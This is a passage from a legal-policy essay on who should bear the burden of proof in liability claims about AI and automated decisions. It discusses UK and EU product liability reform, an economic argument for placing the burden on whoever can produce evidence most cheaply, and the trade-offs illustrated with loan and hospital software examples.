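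Britain is considering a similar change to product liability. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, open for consultation from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products. It also suggests a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The Law Commission expects to report in late 2027. Its review covers England and Wales, while Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. Manufacturers could therefore face different rules of proof within the UK.

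The British proposals cover injury, property damage and data loss, so they would not help the refused applicant either. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes how lawyers would analyse economic harm from AI under ordinary rules on negligence and false statements. Under those rules, the person who lost money generally has to prove that someone was careless.

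### Whether the burden should follow the evidence

These rules share an economic argument, which goes like this:

1. If nobody brings evidence on a point, the party with the burden loses.
2. That party therefore has the most reason to look for evidence.
3. A court reaches accurate decisions at the lowest cost if the party with the most reason to look is also the one that can look most cheaply.
4. Therefore the burden should fall on whoever can produce the evidence most cheaply.

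The organisation can nearly always provide evidence about how a system works at a lower cost than the applicant can. If the lender spends 20,000 dollars on a study of form-filling and has refused 1,000 people, the study costs 20 dollars per person. A single applicant would pay far more for an expert, who would have no data. The applicant can usually provide evidence about her own life more easily, since she can simply mention the school run and the lender could hardly discover it.

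But ease of producing evidence can't be the only test, because a party may have made the evidence hard to get. If the Australian department had asked promptly, it could reasonably have expected claimants to produce a recent payslip. Payslips became hard to find only because the department waited for years. A rule based only on who could find them most easily at the hearing would ignore that delay. Ease also shouldn't decide who has to prove a crime. Even if a subpostmaster could have explained a shortfall more easily than the Post Office, she was entitled to the benefit of any reasonable doubt.

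Moving the burden can also encourage weak claims. Suppose a lender has refused 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and defending each refusal costs 500 dollars. If applicants could demand a full defence without giving a reason, and all of them did, the lender would spend 500,000 dollars to correct 100 mistakes. If applicants first had to point to some sign of error, and 80 of the wrongly refused and 90 of the others could, the lender would spend 85,000 dollars defending 170 refusals and correct 80 mistakes. Correcting the other 20 would have cost another 415,000 dollars, or 20,750 dollars each.

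Many people would think this too much for a small loan, but not for a prison sentence or a family's only income. This is a good argument for a threshold like the one in Article 9, with its height depending on the stakes. It doesn't justify a threshold that an applicant can't meet without the lender's files, because that would put the whole burden back on her.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A competitor could bring a flimsy claim to get hold of a lender's model, but courts can restrict who sees the material, as they already do in disputes about the right to an explanation. The restriction mainly burdens the claimant, who may have to rely on a lawyer or an expert to read evidence she is not allowed to see. This makes it harder for her to argue her own case, though she is better off than if nobody on her side could read the evidence.

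The most serious drawback of putting the burden of proof on the maker is that companies might withdraw useful systems. For example, software that alerts hospitals to blood poisoning might prevent 40 deaths a year, cause 2 by giving false reassurance, and earn its maker 3 million dollars after other costs. If the maker pays 1 million for each death the software causes, it keeps 1 million and goes on selling the software. But suppose 3 more patients die who would have died anyway, and the maker can't prove it. If the burden is on the maker, it pays 5 million, loses 2 million and stops selling the software, and the 40 patients a year whom the software would have saved die.

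The example assumes that the maker can't raise its price, buy insurance or gather better evidence. A hospital might pay 2 million more for software that saves 40 lives. The presumptions in Article 10 also reduce the problem, since patients must at least show that a defect or causal connection is likely. We don't yet know how manufacturers will respond to the directive, but a regulator could watch whether they withdraw products that trials have shown to work. Losing a system that nobody had tested would matter much less. If Robodebt's designers had abandoned it because they could not prove the debts, hundreds of thousands of people would have been better off.

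Much also depends on what the organisation has to prove. If a court required the lender to prove why slow applicants default, a lender that had investigated for a year without success would lose, just like one that had never looked. But under discrimination law, a careful lender can win with tests of its model and records of the alternatives it tried, even if nobody has found out why those applicants default.
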